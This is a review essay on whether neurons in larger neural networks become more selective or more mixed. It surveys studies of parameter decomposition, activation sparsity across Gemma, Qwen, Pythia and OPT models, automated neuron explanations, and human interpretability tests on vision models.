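When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available to VPD over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. They report that VPD's count also levelled off in every other model they have decomposed, including toy models whose mechanisms they knew. So VPD's count depends much less on the researchers' choice of capacity than an SAE's does.

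The main decomposition, which used a slightly different definition of "in use", had 9,972 live subcomponents across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, fewer than the 12,288 neurons in the MLP layers alone. The gap is much larger in some parts of the model. By the study's figures, the MLP in the second of the four layers had 3,072 neurons but only 462 live subcomponents across its two matrices. Linsefors, one of the study's co-authors, cites this finding as evidence against superposition among neurons.

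It is evidence for that view, but it has several weaknesses. A low count is possible even for random weights, because each MLP matrix in this model connects 3,072 neurons to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so 768 subcomponents are always enough to write it exactly. Stronger evidence is that the model needed an average of only 205 subcomponents per token, about 2% of those alive.

The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents marked as necessary, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With every subcomponent switched on, the loss was 2.72, so the missing ability is mostly in subcomponents that VPD found but wrongly marked as unnecessary on some tokens. Marking them correctly might require more subcomponents, or it might only mean using the same ones more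 often.

A subcomponent can also do more than one job. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative. They also describe a toy network with 64 separate circuits. If the method were rewarded only for using few subcomponents at a time, it could merge each group of eight circuits into one and find eight parts instead of 64. They added a penalty on frequently used subcomponents to discourage such merging, but aren't confident that it is the best choice. A feature count based on VPD may therefore be too low, whereas SAEs tend to inflate the count by splitting features.

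VPD counts parts of the weights, which aren't quite the same as features. Counting combinations such as "social security" as features gives a higher number than VPD's. VPD's count may be more useful for predicting whether neurons are mixed, because it concerns the computations that neurons carry out. But so far it comes from small models, and nobody has used it to compare models of different sizes.

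### A measurement across model sizes

A direct test would apply one decomposition method to a family of models that differ only in width and have the same training data. The method's count should level off as its own capacity rises and should vary little between random seeds. Researchers could then fit the count $C$ against the number of neurons $N$:

$$C \propto N^{\gamma}$$

If the largest model has a hundred times as many neurons as the smallest, the number of features per neuron would fall by a factor of 2.5 between them at a $\gamma$ of 0.8 and rise by the same factor at a $\gamma$ of 1.2. A $\gamma$ near 1 would leave the ratio roughly unchanged. A constant ratio near one feature per neuron would fit Cammarata's view that neurons are selective at every size, while a constant ratio of five would require neurons to be mixed at every size, as expected if there are endlessly many rare features.

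The comparison also has to hold the decomposition's accuracy fixed. If a decomposition preserves most of a small model's ability but only a little of a large model's, it is probably missing more features in the large one, and the estimate of $\gamma$ will be too low. Allowing the same rise in loss for every model would help. inneratom-ai did this when comparing how many neurons 23 open models need per token, and it could work for subcomponents too.

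Researchers could calibrate feature counts using artificial tasks like the two that Huang and colleagues inserted into training text. If they inserted a few thousand, they would know roughly how many features each model had learned from them and could check how many of those the decomposition found. If it found 80% in a small model and 30% in a large one, they could correct the total counts for that difference.

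Rare features are probably the hardest part of the measurement. Every count needs a cut-off frequency below which a component is treated as dead, and Bushnaq and colleagues set theirs at about one use per million tokens. If larger models mainly add features that are rarer than this, a fixed cut-off will hide most of the growth. Researchers would have to repeat the count with lower cut-offs and see whether $\gamma$ keeps rising. Each tenfold reduction in the cut-off would require about ten times as much text.

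## Does each input use a smaller share of a larger model

Active neurons are easier to count than features, and population sparseness is the fraction of neurons that don't respond to a given token. If extra neurons only divide the same inputs more finely, as in the efficient-coding theory of tuning width, about the same number of neurons should be active on each token at every model size. The active fraction would then be a tenth as large in a model with ten times as many neurons. If larger models also represent more about each token, the number of active neurons should rise, and the active fraction should fall more slowly or stay level.

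### Sparse activity in ReLU transformers

The first measurements came from models with the ReLU function, which outputs exactly zero for inactive neurons and so makes the active ones easy to count. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained language models from the T5 family and a transformer for images. Before training, about half the neurons were active on any input, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% were active in the base-sized T5 model, with layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%, and 6.3% were active in the image model.

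They then widened only the MLP layers of T5, which is closer to what the theories describe than most comparisons between models. A smaller percentage of neurons were active in the wider layers, though the number of active neurons rose. Deeper models were also sparser. In many middle layers of a 32-layer model, fewer than 1% of neurons were active.

In the first layer of the base T5 model, about 93.5% of neurons were active on less than 10% of tokens, and every neuron was active at least occasionally. The low average therefore didn't come from a few neurons that were always active and others that never were.

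In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They found that many neurons were dead, meaning that they never activated on a varied sample of over 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% were dead.

Dead neurons lower the share of active neurons without making any other neuron more selective. If each live neuron is active on 10% of tokens, the share is 10% in a layer with no dead neurons and 3% in a layer where 70% are dead. But live neurons were also active less often in larger OPT models, so dead neurons don't account for the whole trend.

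Some of these neurons may just respond very rarely. A neuron that responds to one token in a billion has about a 2% chance of responding at least once in 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues note that such rare responses would fit their view that models dedicate neurons to specific concepts. But a neuron that training had pushed permanently below zero would look the same in the sample.

Their token detectors are better evidence of selectivity. A neuron counted as a token detector if at most five or so tokens each activated it at least 95% of the time and together accounted for at least 95% of its activity. Each neuron's tokens were mostly variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". Larger models had more of these neurons, and the largest had 5,351, well under 1% of its neurons.

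Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors only in the first half of each network, because they had found the dead neurons and sparse activity there. They suggest that word-level patterns, which early layers mostly handle, are few enough for a large model to give many of them their own neurons. The finer meanings handled by later layers may outnumber the neurons at every size they tested. If so, a larger model's extra neurons would allow more specialisation in early layers, but new features would take them up in later layers.

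The OPT model with 350 million parameters was an exception, with no dead neurons. Its developers had placed a normalisation step after each block instead of before it, so a fairly small design choice mattered more than the difference in size from the nearest OPT models.

### Counting neurons that are never exactly zero

Most newer language models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which turn negative sums into small negative values instead of zeros. Almost every neuron is then slightly active on every token. Researchers therefore ask how many neurons they can switch off on each token before the model gets noticeably worse.

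Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, looked at the vector $n_i$ that each neuron adds to the residual stream and switched off the neurons whose vectors were shortest. If $D$ is the set of neurons switched off in a layer, the relative error in that layer's output is

$$\frac{\big\|\sum_{i \in D} n_i\big\|}{\big\|\sum_i n_i\big\|}$$

The method keeps this error equal across layers and raises it until the model's perplexity has risen by 1%. It is also useful for ReLU models. In one with 800 million parameters, it counted 61% fewer neurons as active than a count of non-zero values, so most of the non-zero activations hardly mattered.

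Luo and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters and similar width-to-depth ratios. During training, the share of active neurons fell in ReLU models and rose in SiLU models, approaching a limit in both cases. The estimated limit hardly depended on model size. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 points with SiLU. A ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters had a limit of 6.5%, close to those of the smaller models. If the share stays constant, the number of active neurons grows in proportion to the size of the network.

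This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one from T5, because the two groups changed different things. Li and colleagues widened only the MLP layers, while Luo and colleagues enlarged the whole model and extrapolated to unlimited training data. The extrapolation matters because larger models approached their limits more slowly. In a SiLU model the share rises during training, so a large model still far from its limit looks sparser than it would with more training. Comparisons of finished models usually don't correct for this, so they may attribute to size an effect that comes partly from incomplete training.

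*BitSparse* (2026) reports that 82% of activations are zero in a model with 162 million parameters and 93% are zero in one with 8 billion. The two models have quite different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Critical sparsity in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested fully trained models that people use. On each token, they ranked a layer's neurons by the absolute value of their activations, kept the largest until these added up to a fraction $p$ of the total, and switched off the rest. For example, with activations of 6, 2, 1 and 1, a $p$ of 0.8 keeps two neurons. They lowered $p$ until the model's average accuracy on nine tasks fell to 99% of the original. The critical sparsity is the share of neurons switched off at that point.

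The clearest trend was in the Gemma 3 family. The neuron counts in this table follow from the models' layer sizes:

| Gemma 3 model | Neurons | Critical sparsity | Neurons kept per token | Kept per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 180,000 | 50.2% | 89,000 | 3,400 |
| 4 billion | 348,000 | 58.6% | 144,000 | 4,200 |
| 12 billion | 737,000 | 69.5% | 225,000 | 4,700 |
| 27 billion | 1,333,000 | 74.1% | 345,000 | 5,600 |

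The share of neurons that the model needs fell by about half, but the number it needs almost quadrupled. Critical sparsity also rose in Llama models, from 44% at 1 billion parameters to 52% at 8 billion.

In Qwen2.5 the trend was uneven. Critical sparsity fell from 71% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 61% in the 7-billion one, and from 72% in the 14-billion model to 66% in the 32-billion one. In both cases the larger model had much wider MLP layers, which Li and colleagues' experiment would suggest should raise sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute the unevenness to how width and depth change across this family. It may also be partly noise, because the two drops nearly disappear in the versions of these models trained further to follow instructions.

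Further training can change sparsity a good deal. It raised the critical sparsity of the largest Gemma 3 model from 74% to 84% without adding any neurons.

Critical sparsity could be higher in larger models even if their neurons are no more selective. A larger model may score the right answer further above the alternatives, so that more of its activity can be removed before its answer changes. Its neurons may also duplicate one another more. Szatkowski and colleagues estimated how many directions a layer's activations effectively vary along, and found that this number was a smaller fraction of the layer's width in larger models. Some of the neurons that a large model can do without on a given token may therefore be redundant, rather than specialised in something absent from that token.

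### A fixed loss budget across 23 models

Measuring the loss avoids the problem with margins because the loss changes even when a model's predictions shift too little to change its answers. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts (the separate feed-forward blocks) that each token used, leaving the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in every layer. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

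The 92.2% figure excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule. When the ranking covered all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit. The model is still sparse, but somewhat less so than the 92.2% figure suggests.

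In November 2026, inneratom-ai applied the 2.9% budget to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
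| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The figure of 286,000 neurons for the largest model is reasonably close to the 345,000 implied by Szatkowski and colleagues' figures, even though one measurement used loss and the other accuracy.

The Gemma 3 figures allow a rough comparison with efficient coding. Suppose the number of neurons needed per token, $A$, grows as a power of the total number of neurons, $N$. Between the smallest and largest models, $N$ grew 36-fold and $A$ grew 20.5-fold, so

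$$A \propto N^{\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\ln 20.5}{\ln 36} \approx 0.84$$

The tuning-width theory predicts a $\theta$ of 0, however many stimulus variables the neurons encode. Luo and colleagues found a constant share, which corresponds to a $\theta$ of 1. At a $\theta$ of 0.84, doubling the neurons raises the number needed by 79% and lowers the share by about 10%.

Part of the gap comes from depth. The theory describes a single population of neurons, while larger models have more layers and so more populations. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, Szatkowski and colleagues' figures give a $\theta$ of about 0.67 for the whole network but only 0.42 for a single layer. Within a layer, the width grew 3.1-fold and the number of neurons kept grew 1.6-fold.

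The loss budget probably also adds to the gap, because it is a percentage of each model's starting loss, which is lower for larger models. A rise of 2.9% is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. With the same absolute budget, the larger model could do without more of its neurons, and its $\theta$ would be lower.

Even so, I would be surprised if these corrections brought $\theta$ down to 0.

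Larger models activate more neurons per token, which suggests that they represent more about each token and that the extra neurons do not only divide the same inputs into finer categories.

The shares also limit how specific the average neuron can be. Lifetime and population sparseness have the same average, so in the largest Gemma 3 model the average neuron is needed on about one token in five. A neuron for JavaScript or Colorado would be needed far less often in ordinary text. Such neurons may still be common if others are needed on nearly every token and raise the average.

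### Selective neurons or sorted tokens

In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the sparsity is built into the design. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token, and the others compute nothing. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, uses 8 of its 128 experts in each layer, so the router alone turns off about 94% of the expert neurons for each token. Within the chosen experts, Szatkowski and colleagues found critical sparsity comparable to that of dense models, although some individual experts were much sparser. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) exploits the sparsity within experts by using only the neurons with the highest gate values in each chosen expert, and reports better results on standard tasks than ordinary mixture-of-experts models.

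Neurons in these models also look more selective. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared them with neurons in dense models using sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a property from only a few neurons. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap widened as the router selected a smaller share of the experts.

This has two possible explanations. Training may produce more specialised neurons when each expert handles a narrower range of text. Alternatively, the neurons may be as mixed as before, but the router keeps most of their possible triggers away from them. Suppose a neuron's weights make it respond to both JavaScript and French, but the router sends all French text to other experts. In practice, the neuron then responds only to JavaScript. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes the router as this kind of filter.

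inneratom-ai tested the second explanation in two mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective there, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent them. inneratom-ai then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for sorting similar items into clusters, instead of with the router. The neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens first, which would make almost any neuron look narrower. If a neuron responds to 1,000 different tokens spread evenly over 50 groups, it responds to only about 20 in any one group.

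This check doesn't yet cover Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Goodfire's findings come from. The choice of expert in that model depends much less on which token is being processed, so sorting may explain less of the selectivity.

Routing inputs to different experts can't be the whole explanation in every model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified the most important neurons for different domains of text and tested whether routing alone could account for the differences. If it could, the neurons within an expert would have the same order of importance in every domain. An expert might contribute ten neurons to one domain's set and six to another's, but those six would always be among the ten. The real sets overlapped less than this, especially among the top 1% of neurons. Different domains relied on largely different neurons even within the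 experts they shared, so some of the selection happens at the level of individual neurons.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied how routing affects superposition in toy models that compress 100 features. A dense model with 20 dimensions represented more than 20 features. Models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts showed less superposition as the number of experts increased, and tended to represent only about one feature per dimension. Features in different experts can't interfere when only one expert is active, so routing separates features that would otherwise overlap.

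The dense model still had a lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. This gap is consistent with superposition being useful to a network. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" when it overlaps little with others, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. Their result therefore supports the claim that routing reduces superposition, but it doesn't show that routing makes individual neurons selective.

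### Sparse activity without coherent meaning

Li and colleagues' own experiments give the strongest reason not to read sparse activity as a sign of meaning. They trained image transformers on photographs with random labels, and on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active after training, even though the random pixels contained no objects or shapes for neurons to specialise in.

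They also tried an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that the network never saw the same example twice and couldn't memorise its data. In some middle layers, 10% to 20% of the neurons were then active, more than with photographs but still far below the 50% at the start of training.

The first steps of training may explain part of this. Suppose a network's output is the sum of its neurons' activations $a_j$ multiplied by their output weights $v_j$, and training minimises half the squared distance between that output and a target $y$. The effect of neuron $i$'s activation on the error is

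$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = a_i\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j) - v_i \cdot y$$

At the start of training, the output weights are random and unrelated to one another or to the target, so the last two terms average zero. The first term is positive for any active neuron, so lowering that neuron's activation reduces the error on average, whatever the data contain. This happens because a neuron with random output weights mostly adds noise. Li and colleagues point out that this argument applies only early in training, since the weights soon come to depend on the targets.

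Sparsity also depends on the activation function. Luo and colleagues' ReLU models were always sparser than SiLU models of the same size, although both performed about equally well on tasks. Models with similar abilities can therefore differ considerably in how many neurons they use per token.

Networks trained on random images could serve as a control for more direct tests of selectivity. If their neurons score about as high on a test as those of a network trained on photographs, the test is probably measuring only how rarely the neurons are active.

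## Do individual neurons become easier to describe as models grow

Researchers have also tested selectivity more directly. They have searched for the neuron that best detects a known feature, asked an AI model to describe what a neuron responds to, and asked people to predict which pictures activate a given neuron. Several of these studies compared models of different sizes, but the trends they found differ, largely because they measured different things.

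### Searching for one neuron per feature

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect more than 100 labelled features, such as whether a text is in French. Each probe could use at most $k$ neurons, and they lowered $k$ from 256 to 1. If a probe still works at $k = 1$, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature.

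On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupations, became easier to detect from a few neurons as models grew. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. Some of the simplest properties of text were easiest to detect in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models learn a longer list of features. Small models already represent parts of speech, so extra size changes little, while many facts get their own neuron only in a large enough model. Splitting works against this trend. When a larger model has several narrower neurons in place of one for capital letters, it looks worse on the score that Gurnee and colleagues used, which was again $F_1$:

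$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the fraction of the flagged inputs that have the feature and $R$ is the fraction of the inputs with the feature that the probe flags. Suppose half of all capitalised tokens are abbreviations. A small model's neuron for capitals in general could score 1. A larger model's neuron for abbreviations would have a $P$ of 1 but an $R$ of only 0.5, so it would score 0.67, although it is the more selective of the two.

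A low score for single neurons can also mean that the model combines several selective ones. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. With a third neuron for football, a probe could identify living female footballers, but only by using all three.

The method keeps only the best neurons, and a larger model has more to choose from, so the scores are weak evidence about typical neurons. A rising score is evidence that more of the tested features have a dedicated neuron somewhere in the model, even if most other neurons respond to a mix of features.

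### Explanation scores by model size

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to describe every neuron in a model. They gave GPT-4 the texts that most activated a neuron and asked for a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

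Of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model, just over 1,000, or 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that scores also fell steeply as the model being explained grew. OpenAI suggested that larger models might score lower because their later layers are harder to explain. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, reports a similar decline in later layers for a method that represents each neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it.

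Scores can fall without neurons becoming less selective, because errors lower the correlation more when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts 90% of a neuron's activations and wrongly predicts activity on 1% of the other tokens. If the neuron is active on 10% of tokens, the correlation is 0.89. If it is active on 0.1% of tokens, the correlation is 0.27, because more than nine in ten of the predicted activations are now false. The average neuron is active on a smaller share of tokens in many larger models, so scores could fall even if the explanations were equally good.

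Bills and colleagues also scored explanations on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron. This method gave higher scores, but it puts extra weight on the strongest activations.

The scores also rose with the explainer's capabilities, and GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people. OpenAI noted that a short explanation can't describe a neuron with complex behaviour, and that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for. If larger models have more neurons like these, an explainer of fixed ability would do worse on those models, whether or not the neurons were mixed.

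*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the method in two ways. The first checks whether a neuron is active on the inputs its explanation describes. The second changes the neuron's value and checks whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. Atkinson and Feucht draw on this audit when they argue that predicting activations isn't enough and that many of the highest-scoring explanations are extremely vague.

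Explainers have improved since then. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that, after fine-tuning, a model explained its own workings better than a different, more capable model did. If a comparison uses the same explainer for every model, its results could therefore partly reflect how well the explainer suits each one. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to explain neurons with more than one meaning.

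The 2026 audits of Qwen models make it doubtful that neurons in large models are as hard to describe as the 2023 scores suggested, but the audits used different criteria and didn't compare model sizes.

### Human tests on vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new pictures activated it more. The units were neurons in the vision transformers and channels in the other networks. A channel applies the same detector at every position in the picture.

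The study covered nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and the researchers picked about 84 units at random from each. When the explanations were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the smallest and oldest one. Training on 400 million pictures instead of 1 million made no practical difference either.

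Random selection makes this a better test of the typical unit than sparse probing is. But the largest model had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the nine models also differed in architecture and training. Those differences could have hidden an effect of size.

People understood much less about the units than the 80% suggests. The new pictures were among those that activated the unit most and least. When the researchers used less extreme pictures, from around the 99th percentile of activations at the strong end and a comparable point at the weak end, accuracy fell sharply in both models they tested. Units that people understood well in the easy test weren't reliably easy to understand in the harder one. The researchers also found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit was active and how well people understood it, which is further evidence that sparse activity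 is a poor stand-in for selectivity.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that judges how similar two pictures are. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the pictures that activate a unit most and least, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new pictures. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity between a new picture and a set, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

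$$p = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(c\,\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here the logistic function turns any number into a probability, and $c$ is a constant fitted to human results. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices. The scores correlated with the human results at 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for single units.

This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models had lower average scores, with a correlation of about $-0.5$. GoogLeNet had the highest average. The best units scored about the same in every model, and most of the difference came from the worst ones. Suppose ordinary units score 0.91 on average and uninterpretable ones 0.55. A model with 30% uninterpretable units would then average 0.80, even though its other units are as clear as those in any other model.

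The study found that interpretability can fall as accuracy improves, even when model size stays the same. As a ResNet-50 network trained, its average interpretability score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined while accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that early detectors for colours and simple shapes give way to more complex ones. If so, a more accurate model may score lower because it has learned more complex features, not because its units mix unrelated ones.

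By contrast, convolutional and linear layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network tended to have higher scores, as superposition theory would predict if the list of features were fixed. But scores also rose with depth through most of the network, and the researchers acknowledge that depth might explain some of the effect of width.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the original human test. They replaced the strongly activating example pictures with ones from the middle of the activation range, which should have given participants almost no useful information. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could work out what the unit did not respond to. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original test, at 83% compared with 80%, but the transformer's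 score was about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50's only about 23. The automated score imitates the same test, so it may have the same flaw.

Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new picture where a feature should be active. They tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, on a scale where 50 is chance. Of the two models trained on labelled pictures, the larger was twice as wide and scored 86, against 80.3 for the smaller. But four models of about the same size as the larger one, trained with other methods, scored only 71 to 79.7, so the training method made more difference than doubling the width. Participants' written descriptions fitted the features of the two models trained on labelled pictures about equally well, so the wider model's advantage also depends on the measure.

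### The claim that monosemantic neurons decline

*Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. It cited Gurnee and colleagues as evidence that such neurons are "sparser" in larger models. But Gurnee and colleagues had found that representations became sparser on average, meaning that a probe needed fewer neurons to detect a feature. If anything, that suggests larger models have more dedicated neurons.

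Wang and colleagues switched off a French neuron in Pythia models of three sizes. This hurt performance on French text less in the larger models, as Gurnee and colleagues had also found. But the neuron still mattered mainly for French at every size, so it hadn't become noticeably more mixed. In Gurnee and colleagues' measurements, the neuron's effect on the loss fell 40-fold between the smallest and largest models, about as much as the number of neurons grew. Each neuron may simply contribute less when there are more of them.

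A more direct test came from Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*. They took 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their score for an activation $a$ is

$$\phi(a) = \frac{(a - \bar a)^2}{s^2}$$

where $\bar a$ is the neuron's average activation and $s^2$ its variance. For each neuron, they found the labelled feature with the highest average score, such as one of nine European languages. They then compared the scores on that feature with the scores on all inputs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and runs from 0 to 1. The statistic fell as models grew, on all three sets of labels.

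This is the best evidence for the decline, because it uses random neurons and models trained on the same text. But the statistic also falls if neurons respond to narrower things than the labels describe. Suppose the nine languages are equally common and a neuron is active on all French text and nothing else. The two distributions then differ by $1 - \tfrac{1}{9}$, or 0.89. If another neuron is active only on the 10% of French texts that are about farming, which are 1.1% of all texts, the statistic is only 0.09, even though this neuron is more selective.

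A neuron that responds only to farming, in any language, would score close to zero. If larger models use their extra neurons mainly for features that aren't on the list of labels, the average score will fall even if every neuron is selective. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the choice of labelled data.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, had already disputed the claim, using a measure that Gurnee and colleagues derived from a neuron's weights. The reasoning behind it is easiest to see for $n$ feature directions spaced evenly in a plane, with an angle $\theta = 360°/n$ between neighbours. Suppose a neuron must give an output of 1 for its own feature and just stay off for the two nearest ones. Its input weights $u$ and constant $b$ then have to satisfy

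$$\|u\| = \frac{1}{1-\cos\theta}, \qquad b = -\frac{\cos\theta}{1-\cos\theta}$$

The length of $u$ rises from 2 with 6 features to about 7.5 with 12, while $b$ falls from $-1$ to about $-6.5$. Large weights combined with a strongly negative constant therefore suggest crowded features.

By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1.4-billion model was more monosemantic than the 1-billion one. The two largest GPT-2 models scored above the medium-sized one, while GPT-Neo, which is larger still, scored below all three. Yan and colleagues concluded that monosemanticity had no clear relation to size. Their measure is indirect too, since a neuron that responds to a single rare feature may also need a strongly negative constant to stay inactive the rest of the time.

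### Suppressing selective neurons on purpose

If monosemantic neurons limited the performance of large models, suppressing them during training should improve it. Wang and colleagues first tried this in 2023 by fine-tuning networks of up to 88 million parameters and reported better results on language, image and physics tasks. In 2025, they trained Pythia models of 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, penalizing the 2% of activations with the highest scores $\phi$ in the two middle layers.

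Without worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy on three tests changed as follows:

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Random dropout | Penalty on high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 46.7% | 46.5% | 47.8% |
| 410 million | 52.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 2.8 billion | 56.4% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did equally well at 410 million parameters. Every model scored below 25% on ARC-Challenge, one of the three tests. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so small gains on that test mean little. The models also had only a tenth of the usual number of training steps.

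A larger problem is that these experiments didn't target neurons in the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to the residual stream, at the output of whole transformer blocks. They count 5,242,880 "neurons" per layer in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which is its residual width of 2,560 multiplied by 2,048 token positions. The residual stream has no privileged axes, so discouraging extreme values in individual coordinates may act as a general regulariser. The gains are therefore weak evidence that selective MLP neurons harm performance.

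Yan and colleagues recommended the opposite after finding that training language models on human preferences raised their measures of monosemanticity. They reported further improvements after adding a penalty that makes a model's activations less alike for different inputs. But rotating all the activations together doesn't change how similar two inputs' activations are, as in the French and JavaScript example. Training could therefore lower that similarity without making any neuron more selective. Neither group directly changed how selective MLP neurons are, so both could have improved their models without contradicting each other.

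### Average, count and share

The table lists these results alongside the matching of Rosetta neurons. The last column shows the trend as models grow, unless it names another variable.

| Study | Measure | Models | Quantity | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Detecting known features from a few neurons | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | Best neurons | Up on average, mixed by feature |
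| Bills and colleagues | Predicting activations from explanations | Language models including GPT-2 | Average neuron | Down |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | How far one labelled feature stands out | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | Average neuron | Down |
| Yan and colleagues | Input weights and constant | Pythia and GPT-2 families | Typical neuron | No consistent trend |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) | People's choice between pictures | 9 vision models, 6.8 to 89 million | Average unit | None |
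| Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) | Automated version of that choice | 835 vision models | Average unit | Down with accuracy, up with layer width |
| Colin and colleagues | People's clicks on pictures | 6 vision transformers | Average important SAE feature | Up in one pair |
| Dravid and colleagues | Matches between separately trained models | Language models, about 100 million to 30 billion | Count and share | Count up, share down |

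The two studies of Pythia that used labelled features seem to conflict the most, but their results may be compatible. Suppose the smallest model has a dedicated neuron for 40 of 100 labelled features, and the largest has one for 60. Sparse probing would show an improvement. But a random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain about 3 of the dedicated neurons in the small model and, on average, only 0.1 in the large one. Even if the large model had ten dedicated neurons per feature, the sample would contain only about 1. The best neurons can therefore improve and become more numerous while the average neuron becomes less likely to match any labelled feature.

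The flat results for vision models could also hide a selective minority. If 5% of a model's units are unusually selective, a random sample of 84 contains about 4 of them. Those units could become much clearer in larger models without noticeably changing the average.

Separating these quantities doesn't settle whether the average neuron becomes more mixed. Differences in training text can't explain the Pythia results, but the vision models differ in data, training objective and architecture. Activation functions also matter, since Bills and colleagues raised explanation scores by training models with different ones. Most of the tests rely on the strongest activations, so they could miss trends in weaker ones.

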